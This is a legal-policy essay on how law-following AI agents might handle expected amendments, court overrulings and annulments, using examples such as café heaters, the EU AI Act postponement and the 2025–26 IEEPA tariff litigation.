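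In the reverse case, the old decision bans the heaters and there is a 55 per cent chance that the court will overrule it and allow them. An agent that follows precedent refuses to place the order. One that follows the predicted ruling places it, because the court is more likely than not to allow the heaters. The chance of a penalty is 5 per cent times 45 per cent, or 2.25 per cent. With a penalty of €40,000, the agent that follows the predicted sanction also places the order, and both agents that order the heaters break the law as it stands.

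A worse flaw in the sanction figure is that it depends on how likely anyone is to sue. Suppose the owner would also like a log fire, which the by-law plainly forbids. A court would rule against her 99 per cent of the time, but the fire would be in a hidden courtyard, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that anyone would sue. The chance of a penalty is therefore 0.99 per cent, which makes the illegal fire safer by this measure than the heaters that current precedent allows. When an agent decides whether an act is legal, it should ignore the chance that anyone will sue, just as it should ignore bribery and pardons.

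Using the predicted ruling avoids that flaw, but a small change in the estimated probability can reverse the agent's decision. If another café's agent puts the chance of an overruling at 45 per cent, it will order the same heaters that the first agent refused. Clerkin's results for federal judges suggest that nobody can reliably tell 45 from 55 per cent on a question like this. Stiglitz's model gives well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that outcomes it rates at 75 per cent happen about 75 per cent of the time. But it uses court filings and oral arguments, and its accuracy falls noticeably without the arguments. An agent deciding whether to order heaters has no filings or arguments to use, because nobody has sued yet.

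The 55 per cent figure also applies only if the dispute reaches the highest court. A trial judge would have to follow the old decision, so an agent told to predict "what a court would do" could reasonably answer that the heaters are almost certainly legal. A developer who wants predictions has to specify the court. If the penalty is criminal, the 2.75 per cent figure may also be too high, because under *Bouie* a court could not punish the owner for an order she placed before an unforeseeable change.

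The forecasts are still useful to the owner. An agent that follows precedent can order the heaters and tell her there is a small chance of a lawsuit, which she might well lose. She could then rent heaters for a season instead of buying them.

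## Acting when an amendment is expected

Legislatures usually announce their plans to change the law, while courts change it when a case happens to reach them. A bill has a text, a timetable and often a known majority in favor, so an agent may be fairly sure in April what the law will be in August.

The problem came up early in the discussion of law-following AI, in a 2022 exchange about *Law-Following AI 3*, one of O'Keefe's online posts. A reader named Luke worried that an AI guided by case law would change faster than anyone could foresee, and suggested that it might rely on legislation alone. O'Keefe replied that law-following AI would expose an existing need to take a position on how law evolves, particularly on "predicted changes in the law", but he did not say what that position should be. He added that AI makes this harder because it may both predict the law and take part in the legal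 system.

### How far along the new rule is

Suppose a café owner wants gas heaters for her terrace, and the council may ban them starting on 1 November. What her agent may do about the ban depends on how far the council has got in passing it.

| State of the ban | What it can justify |
|---|---|
| Adopted, effective 1 November | Planning and spending for the change, and declining to arrange any use of gas heaters after 31 October |
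| Tabled, and likely to pass | Telling the owner, preferring equipment that suits both rules, and a short delay if she agrees |
| Forecast only | A mention to the owner if a lot of money is at stake, and otherwise nothing |

The agent can plan around an adopted ban, as it could with the noise-survey rule, though it should check again before November. If the ban has only been proposed, the agent is estimating what the council will do.

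Even an estimate of the chance of a ban can justify a delay. Suppose the heaters cost €8,000 and would resell for €3,000, the council votes in ten days, and the agent puts the chance of a ban at 70 per cent. Buying now carries an expected loss of €3,500, which is 70 per cent of the €5,000 the owner would lose on resale. If waiting for the vote would cost €900 in trade, the agent should recommend waiting. If the owner still tells it to buy, it should do so, because buying the heaters is legal.

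### Caution but not permission

One candidate rule is that an agent may act more cautiously because of an expected amendment but may never rely on one to do what current law forbids. The rule has three premises. First, only enacted law has authority, and even a bill with a safe majority could be abandoned by its supporters. Second, forecasts can be wrong or self-serving. An owner who wants permission will tend to supply optimistic evidence, and an agent built to help her may accept it too readily. Third, an agent can often wait without doing much harm.

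If a bill has no authority to permit anything, as in the first premise, it has no authority to forbid anything either, so it cannot oblige the agent to be cautious under the rule's other half. The reason for caution has to be the owner's interests, which is why she can overrule the agent's caution.

An agent can also break the law by being cautious. If the café's agent deleted old booking records while the privacy statute was still a bill, it would breach its duty to keep those records, even though it might seem to be protecting customers. A better version of the rule is that an agent may consider expected law when choosing among acts that are lawful today, but may not treat any other act as lawful because of it.

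An agent has reason to follow a ban until it expires, even when it is certain to end. Suppose the ban on terrace heaters expires at midnight on Sunday and the owner has a party booked for Saturday. Critics could call it pedantic to apply the ban to the party, since nobody will care by Monday. But the council chose Sunday, and if the agent may move the date to Saturday, it is hard to see why another agent could not move it to Friday.

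The objection has more force when waiting does serious harm. A patient may need a drug whose approval takes effect on Monday, and she may not live that long. The emergency may well be a reason to give her the drug, but that reason would be about as strong if approval were a year away. The coming approval is good evidence that the drug is safe, but it does not authorise anyone to use the drug yet. The agent should therefore look for an emergency exemption under current law and help the doctor apply for it.

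Most delays are less dramatic but still cost money. An agent can reduce the cost by getting quotes, training staff and signing a contract that depends on the amendment passing, so that work starts on the first lawful day. Some cost will remain, and people often avoid it by starting a day or two early. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent take some legal risk over minor matters, and a developer might tolerate an early start on that basis. But this reasoning would cover only trivial breaches, however confident the agent is that the amendment will pass.

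A third objection is that the rule favours existing law. The agent must obey an old ban until the day it ends, but it also becomes more cautious when a new ban is only proposed. If the council were considering whether to legalise gas heaters and ban electric ones, an agent that gave full weight to both the current ban and the proposed one would install neither. Letting the owner overrule the agent's caution removes much of this bias, but the agent would still have to obey an unjust law until its repeal.

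The law in force sometimes permits waiting for an expected amendment. Suppose a housing agency's AI agent has the power, but no duty, to evict tenants this week under a statute that parliament will probably repeal next week. The agent can recommend waiting because the statute does not require it to act now. If the statute required eviction by Friday, the expected repeal would not entitle the agent to wait.

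### A promised indemnity

Now suppose that President Palmer orders military AI agents to fire on peaceful protesters. Her chief of staff tells them that next week Congress will pass an indemnity statute that will protect everyone involved from prosecution and lawsuits. The agents correctly estimate a 95 per cent chance that it will pass.

They should refuse, whatever the size of the estimate, because the law in force forbids the killings. O'Keefe and colleagues bar an agent from counting on a presidential pardon, and an expected indemnity from a legislature is much the same. The effect of an enacted amnesty on past acts is a separate question.

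The forecast also depends partly on what the agents do. If they shoot and Palmer stays in power, her party can pass the statute, but if they refuse, she may lose the majority needed to pass it. The 95 per cent figure may therefore be accurate only if the agents obey, and they cannot use it as an independent reason for obeying.

The promise might reassure a soldier who fears prison, but it could sway an AI agent only if the agent's developers had taught it to treat expected law as if it were already in force, or to weigh its principal's legal risk when deciding whether to obey the order. An AI henchman loyal to Palmer would find a credible indemnity persuasive.

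If Palmer really has the votes, she can ask Congress for authority first. That might take only a few days, but in that time her opponents could object publicly and lawyers could ask a court to intervene before anyone died. A statute passed in advance might still be invalid, but the agents could at least examine its text.

### Who should bear the cost of legal change?

Economists have studied the related question of whether a government should protect people from losses when it changes the law. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about government action resembles other kinds of uncertainty, and that letting markets deal with it seems more efficient than having the government provide relief.

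Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, illustrates the argument by comparing legal change to floods. If a government compensates flood victims, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits in dry years while taxpayers cover the flood damage. Similarly, if a product might prove dangerous and be banned, a manufacturer that expects compensation for a ban will make too much of it beforehand. A manufacturer that expects to bear the loss will make less as a ban becomes more likely. People who dislike the risk can buy insurance, and insurers can charge more for larger investments.

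Kaplow sometimes favours making a reform retroactive. If a product was always harmful but the regulator has only just found out, a manufacturer that expected to be charged for past harm would have a reason to consider all of the harm from the start. But if the product is harmful only because it interferes with a new technology, it did no harm earlier, and a retroactive charge would discourage production for no benefit.

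The argument assumes that reforms are usually good. When a government is about to ban a useful product by mistake, manufacturers who foresee the ban make less of it. Kaplow acknowledges this and attributes some of the bolder statements in his 1986 article to his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

Kaplow also insists that gains and losses call for similar treatment, which seems to count against a rule that lets an expected amendment make an agent more cautious but not more permissive. If a likely ban is a reason to invest less, a likely legalisation should be a reason to invest more. The better version of the rule therefore lets an agent that expects the council to legalise gas heaters reserve a supplier and lay the pipes, if those steps are lawful now. Kaplow's argument is about investment, and it gives no reason to switch the heaters on before they are legal.

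Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, is more sympathetic to grandfathering, which exempts people who followed the old rule from having to meet the new one. In one of his examples, a firm has bought a safety device that leaves a 7 per cent risk of an accident. It then emerges that an accident would do $700,000 of harm. The best device for that level of harm costs $20,000 and leaves a 5 per cent risk.

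- Keeping the old device costs society 7% × $700,000 = $49,000.
- Replacing it costs $20,000 + 5% × $700,000 = $55,000.

The firm should keep its old device, although a new firm should buy the better model. If an accident would instead do $900,000 of harm, and the best device costs $22,000 and leaves a 4 per cent risk, the expected cost is $63,000 for keeping the old device and $58,000 for replacing it. The old firm should then switch too, unless removing the old device costs an additional $8,000, which would make keeping it cheaper. In general, an exemption makes sense when the new device costs more than the additional harm it would prevent.

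The argument applies only to durable precautions. A firm that has inspected its tanks weekly can start inspecting them daily without discarding anything, so Shavell sees no reason to exempt it. He also finds that a firm's first durable precaution should be better than present conditions alone would justify, because the firm will probably keep it when conditions change.

Shavell thinks Kaplow's argument against exemptions holds under strict liability, where firms pay for all the harm they cause. He finds it misleading where the law prescribes a particular precaution, because the firm was never free to choose another and a sensible regulator exempts it only if replacing that precaution would be wasteful.

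An agent advising a café owner should therefore expect a new closing time to apply to every café at once, but check a draft rule on heaters for an exemption covering equipment already installed. If there is one, the earlier advice to wait for the vote could be a mistake.

### An agent with nothing to lose

Both economists assume that somebody responds to gains and losses. Kaplow points out that when a government promises to cover part of a loss, people ignore that part when they plan. An AI agent is in a similar position with respect to the whole loss, because someone else bears it. If the council bans gas heaters the week after the agent buys them, the owner loses €5,000.

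Kaplow's incentive therefore affects the agent's decision only through its principal. If the developer has rewarded the agent for fast, cheap orders, it might ignore the €3,500 expected loss and buy the heaters at once. The developer has to make the agent either count the owner's losses in its plans or report them to her. Reporting is better when the sum is large, since the owner knows how much risk she can bear.

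Insurance could weaken the incentive again. If the company that supplies the agent promises to reimburse customers for any loss from legal change, the owner has little reason to read the agent's warnings. But the supplier would then bear the loss, and it could charge more for riskier purchases, as Kaplow expects an insurer to do.

None of this helps much when the principal is a government. Kaplow points out that a government ordinarily doesn't bear the costs of its actions or receive their benefits, so financial losses may affect its decisions in unpredictable ways. A minister whose agent wastes public money preparing for a law that never passes may lose nothing personally. And no payment would make it acceptable for Palmer's agents to shoot before the statute is enacted. Designers of government agents have to build in the limit on what expected law can permit.

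### The European deadline that moved

In 2026, companies in the European Union faced an expected amendment to the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, duties for many "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in employment, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the European Commission published a package of amendments on 19 November 2025, including one that would postpone these duties.

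Lawyers made reasonably good forecasts. In the spring, Ropes & Gray's *AI Omnibus Trilogue Underway* gave 28 April as the earliest date for a political agreement and July for formal adoption. The talks that began on 28 April failed after twelve hours, but IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026) reported that Parliament and the member states both already supported new dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

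The institutions reached a provisional agreement on 6 May, and Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) records that member states' representatives confirmed it a week later. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* called this timing "the very last minute".

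Suppose a company planned to start selling a high-risk recruitment tool on 1 September 2026 and used an AI agent to manage its compliance. In April, L(1 September | April) still included the high-risk duties. Human advisers read the law the same way. After the talks failed, IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* described the August date as still standing. Angene (2026), in *The Digital AI Omnibus*, advised organisations that use AI in employment to continue preparing.

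The agent should have begun with work that would be useful whichever date applied, such as listing the company's AI systems. PPC Land's *Brussels AI Act talks collapse but the August 2026 deadline holds* quotes René Judak, who heads a unit covering AI, as saying that the real risk is discovering too late that a company has no control over such a list. The agent could also have started on the technical documents, which the company would need by December 2027 in any case.

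The hard choice was whether to spend money that only the early deadline would justify. Suppose the final checks took ten weeks and doing them that summer cost an extra €30,000. To finish by 1 September, the company had to start on 23 June, when Parliament had voted but the Council had not. Starting then would certainly add the €30,000, while waiting for the Council's vote on 29 June would delay the launch by six days if the vote failed. The agent should have explained this to the company and recommended waiting, unless six days of sales were worth a great deal.

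Waiting would not have broken any law, because the company had no duties for the tool until putting it on the market. The advice also fits Shavell's point, drawn from research on irreversible investments, that it is better to wait until the uncertainty clears before taking a step that nobody can undo. His example is cutting down a forest before anyone knows its environmental value.

After 29 June the company could sensibly stop paying for the rushed checks, but the agent still had to look up L(1 September | 1 September) before the launch. If publication had slipped to October, the old duties would have applied in September, and the agent should have refused to release the tool without the checks. The company might then have lost a month's sales because of a rule that everyone expected to disappear, which is a real drawback of the approach. Some firms would no doubt have launched anyway and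 trusted regulators to overlook it.

An agent that had summarised the proposal as "the AI Act is being postponed" would have made a different mistake. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026), core transparency duties still began on 2 August. From 2 December 2026, the amending regulation also adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An agent has to forecast each provision separately, because one bill can relax some duties and tighten others.

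### Rushing to act before a ban

People can also hurry to act before an expected law takes effect. Suppose the council adopts its ban on gas heaters but exempts any already in place by 1 November. The owner tells her agent to install twelve in October. This is lawful, and the agent may do it, since the council chose to leave time for such installations.

The result may still be bad policy. Shavell notes that exemptions can lead firms to start a harmful activity early so that they will be exempt later, and he concludes that governments should grant fewer exemptions than his basic model suggests. Kaplow finds that delayed effective dates can have the same effect when new investors hurry to qualify. AI agents could make the rush much worse by filing thousands of extra applications in one night, where a few months' notice once led to a dozen.

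Lawmakers can respond by setting an earlier cut-off. A Massachusetts statute that Shavell quotes protects building permits from a new zoning rule only if the authorities issued them before the first notice of the public hearing on that rule. The law in force thus gives a mere proposal legal effect. A builder's AI agent that knew the proposed rule had not yet passed, but overlooked the notice, might obtain a permit that is valid in May but subject to the new rule in July.

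Some rushed acts do lasting damage to other people. Kaplow mentions landowners who might cut down a forest to give the government less reason to take the land to protect a species. If felling the trees is still legal, a law-following AI has no legal ground for refusing. Its developer may want it to refuse anyway, since obeying the law is only the minimum for good conduct. In that case, the AI should tell the landowner that its objection is ethical, not legal.

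### Agents that help to change the law

The forest example also shows how an agent can influence the legislation it is trying to predict. It can do the same by drafting amendments, writing to councillors or organising a petition. These activities are often lawful, and the café owner is entitled to campaign for gas heaters.

The danger is greatest if an agent may act on permissions it expects to receive. It could then campaign for the amendment until its forecast passed some threshold, say 90 per cent, and treat that forecast as permission. If the agent has to wait for enactment, raising the forecast alone gains it nothing. It may still want the amendment to pass, but it has to persuade the people who vote.

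Acting quickly can also put pressure on lawmakers. Shavell finds that when a government cannot exempt existing users, the case for leaving the law unchanged is stronger the larger the share of people already engaged in the activity and the higher the cost of their equipment. If agents install gas heaters at 400 cafés before the council's vote, a ban that would have been sensible in September may be wasteful by October, even though each installation was lawful and perhaps no owner intended this result.

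Unequal access to AI would add to the problem. In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe proposes that AI companies making an agreement promise not to use AI against each other in legal proceedings unless the other side has free and equal access to the same technology, so that neither side has AI "super-lawyers" that the other lacks. Lobbying raises the same worry. A restaurant chain's agents could send the council hundreds of well-argued submissions, while the neighbours who want quiet evenings send three letters.

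As a reasonable minimum, an agent should campaign only when its principal has asked it to, and should say whom it represents. It should also show how much its own influence changes its forecast. If the agent thinks the amendment has a 60 per cent chance with the owner's campaign and 45 per cent without, it should give her both figures and wait for the council's decision before lighting the heaters.

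## Laws and orders expected to be annulled

An agent that foresees an annulment has evidence about the law today, because an annulment usually applies retroactively from the day the lawmaker adopted the rule. Foreseeing an amendment instead gives the agent information about future law.

Suppose a city bans live music on café terraces, and a café owner's agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the courts will find the ban unconstitutional. The constitution is already in force and outranks the ban. The agent could therefore argue that booking a band for Friday would comply with the law in force, correctly understood. The rule against relying on an expected amendment does not refute this argument, because the ban can be invalid without any legislature acting.

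### Never law, or a fact with consequences

In 1867 the Tennessee legislature created a board of commissioners to run Shelby County. The board bought shares in a railway and paid for them with county bonds. Tennessee's highest court later held that the statute creating the board was unconstitutional, and a bondholder named Norton sued the county for his money. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Field wrote that "an unconstitutional act is not a law" and that it imposes no duties and gives no protection, as if the legislature had never passed it. Courts often uphold the acts of someone who holds a lawful office without proper title to it, but here the office had never legally existed.

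Chest of Books' *Courts Do Not Nullify Laws*, an extract from an older legal treatise, makes the same point by contrasting such a ruling with a veto, which would end the law only from the day of the veto.

By 1940 the US Supreme Court had moved away from this view. A drainage district in Arkansas could not pay its bonds, and a new federal statute let such bodies reduce their debts through the courts. A federal court approved the district's plan. The Supreme Court then held the statute unconstitutional in another case, and a bank that had stayed out of the plan sued for the full value of its bonds. The Supreme Court ruled against the bank in *Chicot County Drainage District v. Baxter State Bank* (1940). Chief Justice Hughes wrote that a statute's existence before it is held unconstitutional is "an operative fact", with consequences that courts cannot always ignore. The bank could have challenged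 the statute when the federal court was considering the plan, but had not done so.

An Irish case reached a similar result. In May 2006 Ireland's Supreme Court struck down a 1935 offence of having sex with a girl under fifteen, because defendants could not argue that they had made an honest mistake about her age. The offence was older than the constitution, so in law it had lapsed when the constitution took effect in 1937. A man known as A. was in prison after pleading guilty to committing that offence against a twelve-year-old. The High Court released him, but in *A. v. Governor of Arbour Hill Prison* (2006) the Supreme Court sent him back within days. The judges held that a finding of invalidity does not automatically reopen finished cases, and A. had not challenged the statute at his trial.

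On the *Norton* view, the café owner can ignore the music ban at the risk that a court will uphold it. If a court annuls the ban, she never broke the law. The same view is harsh on anyone who relies on a permission that turns out to be invalid, because the permission never protected them.

Under the operative-fact view, people who obey a bad law and wait for its annulment have less hope of relief. The bank and A. both found that a later ruling may not help someone who did not object in time. An agent that complies with a doubtful law should therefore help its principal object early and on the record. The formal models of annulment can show which effects depend on an invalid rule, but judges decide which of those effects survive.

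### A prohibition that may fall

Courts presume that a statute is valid until somebody shows otherwise, and they expect officials to apply it in the meantime. This presumption is a rule about who has to prove what in court, so using it to guide an AI agent's conduct is an extension. There are good reasons to extend it this way.

One reason is scale. A café owner who misjudges the music ban holds one illegal concert, but a widely used agent with a mistaken view of free expression could arrange one at every café in the city. Another is that the agent has no authority to decide whether a law is valid, and it would be odd to give it an authority that even national judges lack over EU measures. In *Foto-Frost* (1987), the European Court of Justice held that a national court may not declare an EU measure invalid, however convinced the judge is, and must refer the question to the Court of Justice.

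The agent should therefore not book the band for Friday. It can tell the owner that the ban looks weak, help her lawyer prepare a challenge, and ask the band about dates after the hearing.

The duty to obey is stricter when the prohibition comes from a court. In 1963, civil rights leaders planned to march in Birmingham, Alabama, on Good Friday and Easter Sunday. The city required a permit for marches, and a state judge, without hearing from the leaders, ordered them not to march without one. They marched anyway. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the US Supreme Court upheld their contempt convictions by five votes to four. It held that they should have asked a court to lift the order before marching, and that because they had disobeyed it, they could not argue in their defense that it was unconstitutional.

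Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham*, the same court reversed a conviction for marching without a permit on that same Good Friday, because the city's ordinance gave officials too much discretion. So a person who breaks an invalid ordinance may have a defence that a person who disobeys an invalid court order lacks. An agent has to check whether a prohibition comes from a law or a court order, and obey a court order until a court sets it aside.

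If the Birmingham marchers had waited, they would have lost the chance to march on Good Friday. Martin Luther King, one of the marchers, wrote from jail that someone who breaks an unjust law should do it openly and accept the penalty. An AI agent cannot show respect for the law in that way, because it has no penalty to accept. A law-following agent would have declined to organise the march. This is a real drawback of the design, though the agent could have drafted an emergency application to lift the order, and people could still have marched without its help.

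Some prohibitions are so plainly invalid that no one has to obey them. The majority in *Walker* left room for an exception for transparently invalid court orders. Under German administrative law, an official decision has no effect if it has an especially serious and obvious defect. A letter from the parks department cancelling a national election would have such a defect. The exception has to stay narrow for an AI agent. It doesn't apply if the agent needs a probability estimate to conclude that a ban is invalid, because the defect is then not obvious.

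### A permission that may fall

Suppose that on Monday President Palmer's party passes a statute that allows the security forces to shoot protesters who ignore an order to disperse, and protects everyone involved from prosecution. The military's AI agents expect the courts to annul it. The statute is in force when the protest begins on Tuesday, unlike the indemnity her chief of staff only promised.

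The presumption of validity is a reason not to defy the statute, but it does not require the agents to shoot. The statute permits the shooting without requiring it, so an agent that holds its fire does not defy the statute. The table compares this statute with the music ban, assuming that an annulment would take effect from the start.

| What the agent does | If the court upholds the law | If the court annuls the law |
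|---|---|---|
| Obeys the music ban | Legal | Legal, but the owner has lost a concert |
| Books the band | Illegal | Legal |
| Holds fire | Legal | Legal |
| Shoots | Legal | Illegal, and nobody can undo it |

An agent that doesn't know whether a court will annul a law can act legally whichever way the court rules, by obeying the law if it prohibits something and not relying on it if it permits something.

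The policy would make agents too timid to be useful if they applied it to every doubtful permission. If a court might annul the statute that allows gas heaters, the owner risks some money and nobody else suffers much, so the agent should explain the risk and let her choose. Refusing can also hurt people. For example, a new statute might let pharmacists supply asthma inhalers without a prescription, and a doctors' association might have a good chance of overturning it. An agent that refused to process these sales would leave patients without medicine because of a ruling that may never come. It makes sense to limit the policy to acts that would gravely and irreversibly harm someone who has not agreed to the risk.

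Germany's Aviation Security Act is a hard case. From January 2005, it allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. President Horst Köhler signed the act but publicly doubted that it was constitutional. In February 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court annulled the provision, partly because a state that kills innocent passengers to save others treats them as mere objects.

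If hijackers had struck in those thirteen months, an AI system controlling a fighter jet would have had good reason to expect the act to be annulled. But people on the ground might have died if it held fire, and a court could not have reversed those deaths any more than the deaths of people on board. Only the defence minister could give the order under the act, so the system would also have been acting under a command. A government considering AI for such a role should settle beforehand who decides, rather than leave the decision to the system's forecast of a constitutional ruling. The people who challenged the German act obtained their ruling without waiting for a hijacking.

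### Good-faith reliance

American law now treats some people who relied on an invalid statute less harshly than the rule in *Norton* would require. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Section 2.04(3) gives a defence to a person who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proves invalid or wrong. The statement can be a statute, a court decision, an administrative permission or an interpretation by the body responsible for enforcing the law.

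The US Supreme Court has also upheld police action taken under a law that was later found invalid. In *Michigan v. DeFillippo* (1979), Detroit police arrested a man under an ordinance that required people they stopped to identify themselves, and they found drugs on him. A state court later held the ordinance unconstitutional. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest and allowed the evidence because the officers had no reason to think the ordinance invalid. It suggested there might be an exception for laws so flagrantly unconstitutional that any reasonably prudent person would see the flaw.

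*Illinois v. Krull* (1987) concerned a statute that let officials inspect the records of licensed car-parts dealers without a warrant. A detective found stolen cars at a Chicago wrecking yard, and the next day a federal court held the statute unconstitutional. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four. Courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and the majority thought there was little misconduct to deter when an officer reasonably followed a statute.

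The reasons for these protections apply only partly to AI. The Model Penal Code's defence spares people from punishment for doing what the state told them was legal. An agent that cannot be punished does not need it, but the café owner might. She could invoke it if she had relied on a statute, but probably not if she had relied only on her agent's opinion that a ban was invalid, because a private agent is not an official source. She would have a better argument if the city's own licensing chatbot had given her the answer, though a court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's reply is an official interpretation.

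Justice O'Connor raised a more troubling point for government agents in her *Krull* dissent, warning that the majority had given legislatures a grace period in which police could search under an invalid statute and keep the evidence. The detective in that case inspected one yard the day before a court struck down the statute. AI agents might search the electronic records of every licensed dealer in Illinois in a day. A government that can search so quickly gains much more from a grace period, which seems a good reason for courts to protect automated searches less.

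It is also unclear what counts as reasonable reliance for an agent. A police officer on the street may have only seconds to decide and cannot read case law, whereas an agent may have compared the ordinance with hundreds of similar ones and put the chance of annulment at 90 per cent. If courts ignored that estimate, a government could benefit from the agent's legal knowledge in every other respect and still claim not to have known that annulment was likely. Courts should probably judge the reliance by what the agent had worked out, even though this gives the government less protection than it would have with a less capable agent.

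An agent should not treat a reliance defence as a reason to act, whatever courts decide. Like the immunities that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss, the defence may protect someone from punishment without making the act legal.

### Paying tariffs that courts had held unlawful

American importers spent almost nine months paying tariffs that a court had already held unlawful. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports in a declared emergency. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs on most goods from Canada, Mexico and China, and then tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. Five small businesses and twelve states sued. On 28 May 2025 the Court of International Trade held the tariffs unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them.

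The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which suspended the ruling. In its order of 10 June in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), the court explained that such interim relief is meant to balance the parties' interests while a case continues, not to settle their rights.

On 29 August the Federal Circuit agreed that the tariffs were unlawful, with four judges dissenting. That evening, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Global Tariffs Found Illegal by US Appeals Court* (2025) reported that the judges had left the tariffs in place. The court had told its clerk to withhold the mandate, the document that puts an appeal ruling into effect, so that the losing side could go to the Supreme Court. An importer's agent that read only the headline might have stopped paying the tariffs. It also needed to know whether the ruling had taken effect.

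An agent that simply counted rulings would have made another mistake by including one from a district court in Washington. That court had also ruled against the tariffs, in a case that two small businesses had brought, but the Supreme Court later threw out the decision because the district court had no jurisdiction.

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Many statutes give the executive the power to regulate, but the government could not identify one in which that power includes taxation. The government stopped collecting the tariffs four days later.

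Under *Norton*, the importers had never owed the money. SCOTUSblog noted, however, that the majority opinion did not address refunds, and that Justice Kavanaugh predicted in his dissent that the process would be a "mess". The government had already promised to repay the businesses that brought the challenge, with interest, and it later extended the promise to others who had sued in the trade court.

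According to the National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*, the government estimated the total at about $166 billion, from more than 330,000 importers. By 26 October 2026 its online system had validated, but not necessarily paid, nearly $138 billion in refunds. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reports that the government had paid more than $115 billion by August.

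Much of the remaining dispute concerns older shipments. An importer deposits an estimated duty when goods arrive, and the customs agency sets the final amount later. More than 80 days after that, the agency generally refuses a refund unless a court has ordered one for that importer. The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … Securing Refunds for Finally Liquidated Entries* explains that importers who filed their own protective suits have a clearer path to a refund than those who paid without suing.

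In July the trade court ordered the agency to recalculate the duties in about 3,700 such suits, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*. Refunds for the importers in those suits began in October. The government argues on appeal that the court cannot order refunds for importers who never sued.

On 8 October the trade court certified a class action on behalf of importers who had not sued. In November their lawyers asked the court to order automatic refunds, and Rogelberg reports that the government had until 9 December to respond. The National Law Review's *IEEPA Refund Litigation Continues as Importers Consider Individual CIT Filings* warned that a two-year limit could begin to affect claims in February 2027. According to Moroses (2026), in *Trade Court Says Tariff Refund Class Pauses Claims Deadline*, the class action suspends that limit for now. On 2 December McLoone (2026), in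 *Customs Working On Next Phases For IEEPA Refund System*, reported that Customs was still extending its refund system to more kinds of shipment.

Tariff refunds do not reach everyone who bore the cost. Money Talks News' *Importers Have Been Refunded Most of $166 Billion in Unlawful Tariffs* reports that the government repays only importers, although shoppers may have paid through higher prices. Customers are suing Costco, Amazon and other retailers for a share. CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs* reports that some of the money is going to consumers.

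After losing in February, the administration imposed a 10 per cent tariff under a different statute. The trade court held it unlawful on 7 May, and the Federal Circuit again suspended the judgment. JURIST's *Federal appeals court keeps Trump's 10 percent global tariff in place* reports that three importers who had won in the trade court had to resume paying while the appeal continued. An AI agent working for one of them would have needed to know about the suspension as well as the trade court's ruling.

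### Comparing the options

In September 2025, an importer's agent could recommend complying, complying under protest, not importing the goods, or seeking a ruling. Making a false declaration to avoid the duty was illegal, however weak the legal case for the tariffs looked.

Suppose a shipment of café chairs will earn $130,000 before a duty of $100,000. The agent estimates a 70 per cent chance that the Supreme Court will reject the tariffs. If it does, the agent estimates that an importer who only pays the duty has a 60 per cent chance of a refund, and that one who also files a protective suit, which costs $5,000, has a 95 per cent chance. These figures are invented and exclude interest.

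- Paying and waiting is worth $30,000 + 70% × 60% × $100,000 = $72,000.
- Paying and filing a suit is worth $25,000 + 70% × 95% × $100,000 = $91,500.
- Not importing the chairs is worth nothing.

The suit raises the chance of a refund by 35 percentage points, so it is worth its cost if the chance of annulment is above about 14 per cent. Bringing the leading case itself would cost the importer far more and add little when other businesses are already arguing the point.

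The calculation assumes that the importer can do without $100,000 for a year or more. A small firm that would go bankrupt before the refund arrived should probably not import the chairs, even if a refund is likely, because the refund would come too late to reverse the loss.

| Option | When it suits an agent |
|---|---|
| Comply | Annulment is unlikely, or the loss is small |
| Comply under protest | Annulment is a real possibility, and recovery may depend on having objected |
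| Abstain | The law does not require the act, and the act could do serious harm that nobody can undo |
| Seek a ruling | A court can decide before the harm occurs, and nobody else has brought the case |

Judges weigh similar considerations when asked to suspend a measure before ruling on its validity. In *Zuckerfabrik* (1991), the European Court of Justice allowed national courts to suspend national measures based on an EU regulation while its validity was in question. The national court must have serious doubts about the regulation's validity, and the person asking must face serious and irreparable damage. Purely financial loss does not normally qualify. Only courts can use this test to suspend a law, but it is a sensible guide to when an agent should decline to use a permission.

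By that standard, importers should pay and claim the money back, since a 70 per cent chance of annulment makes a protective suit worthwhile. Palmer's agents should hold their fire, because even a 30 per cent chance of annulment means a substantial risk of killing people unlawfully, which cannot be undone.

### Does the agent usurp the courts?

An agent that declines to use a permission because it expects a court to annul the statute usually breaks no law. It may seem to be taking over the court's job of deciding whether the statute is valid, but its opinion binds nobody. Other people can still use the permission, and a court can still uphold it. An agent that ignored the music ban, however, would be putting its own view of the constitution in place of a rule that the council had made binding.

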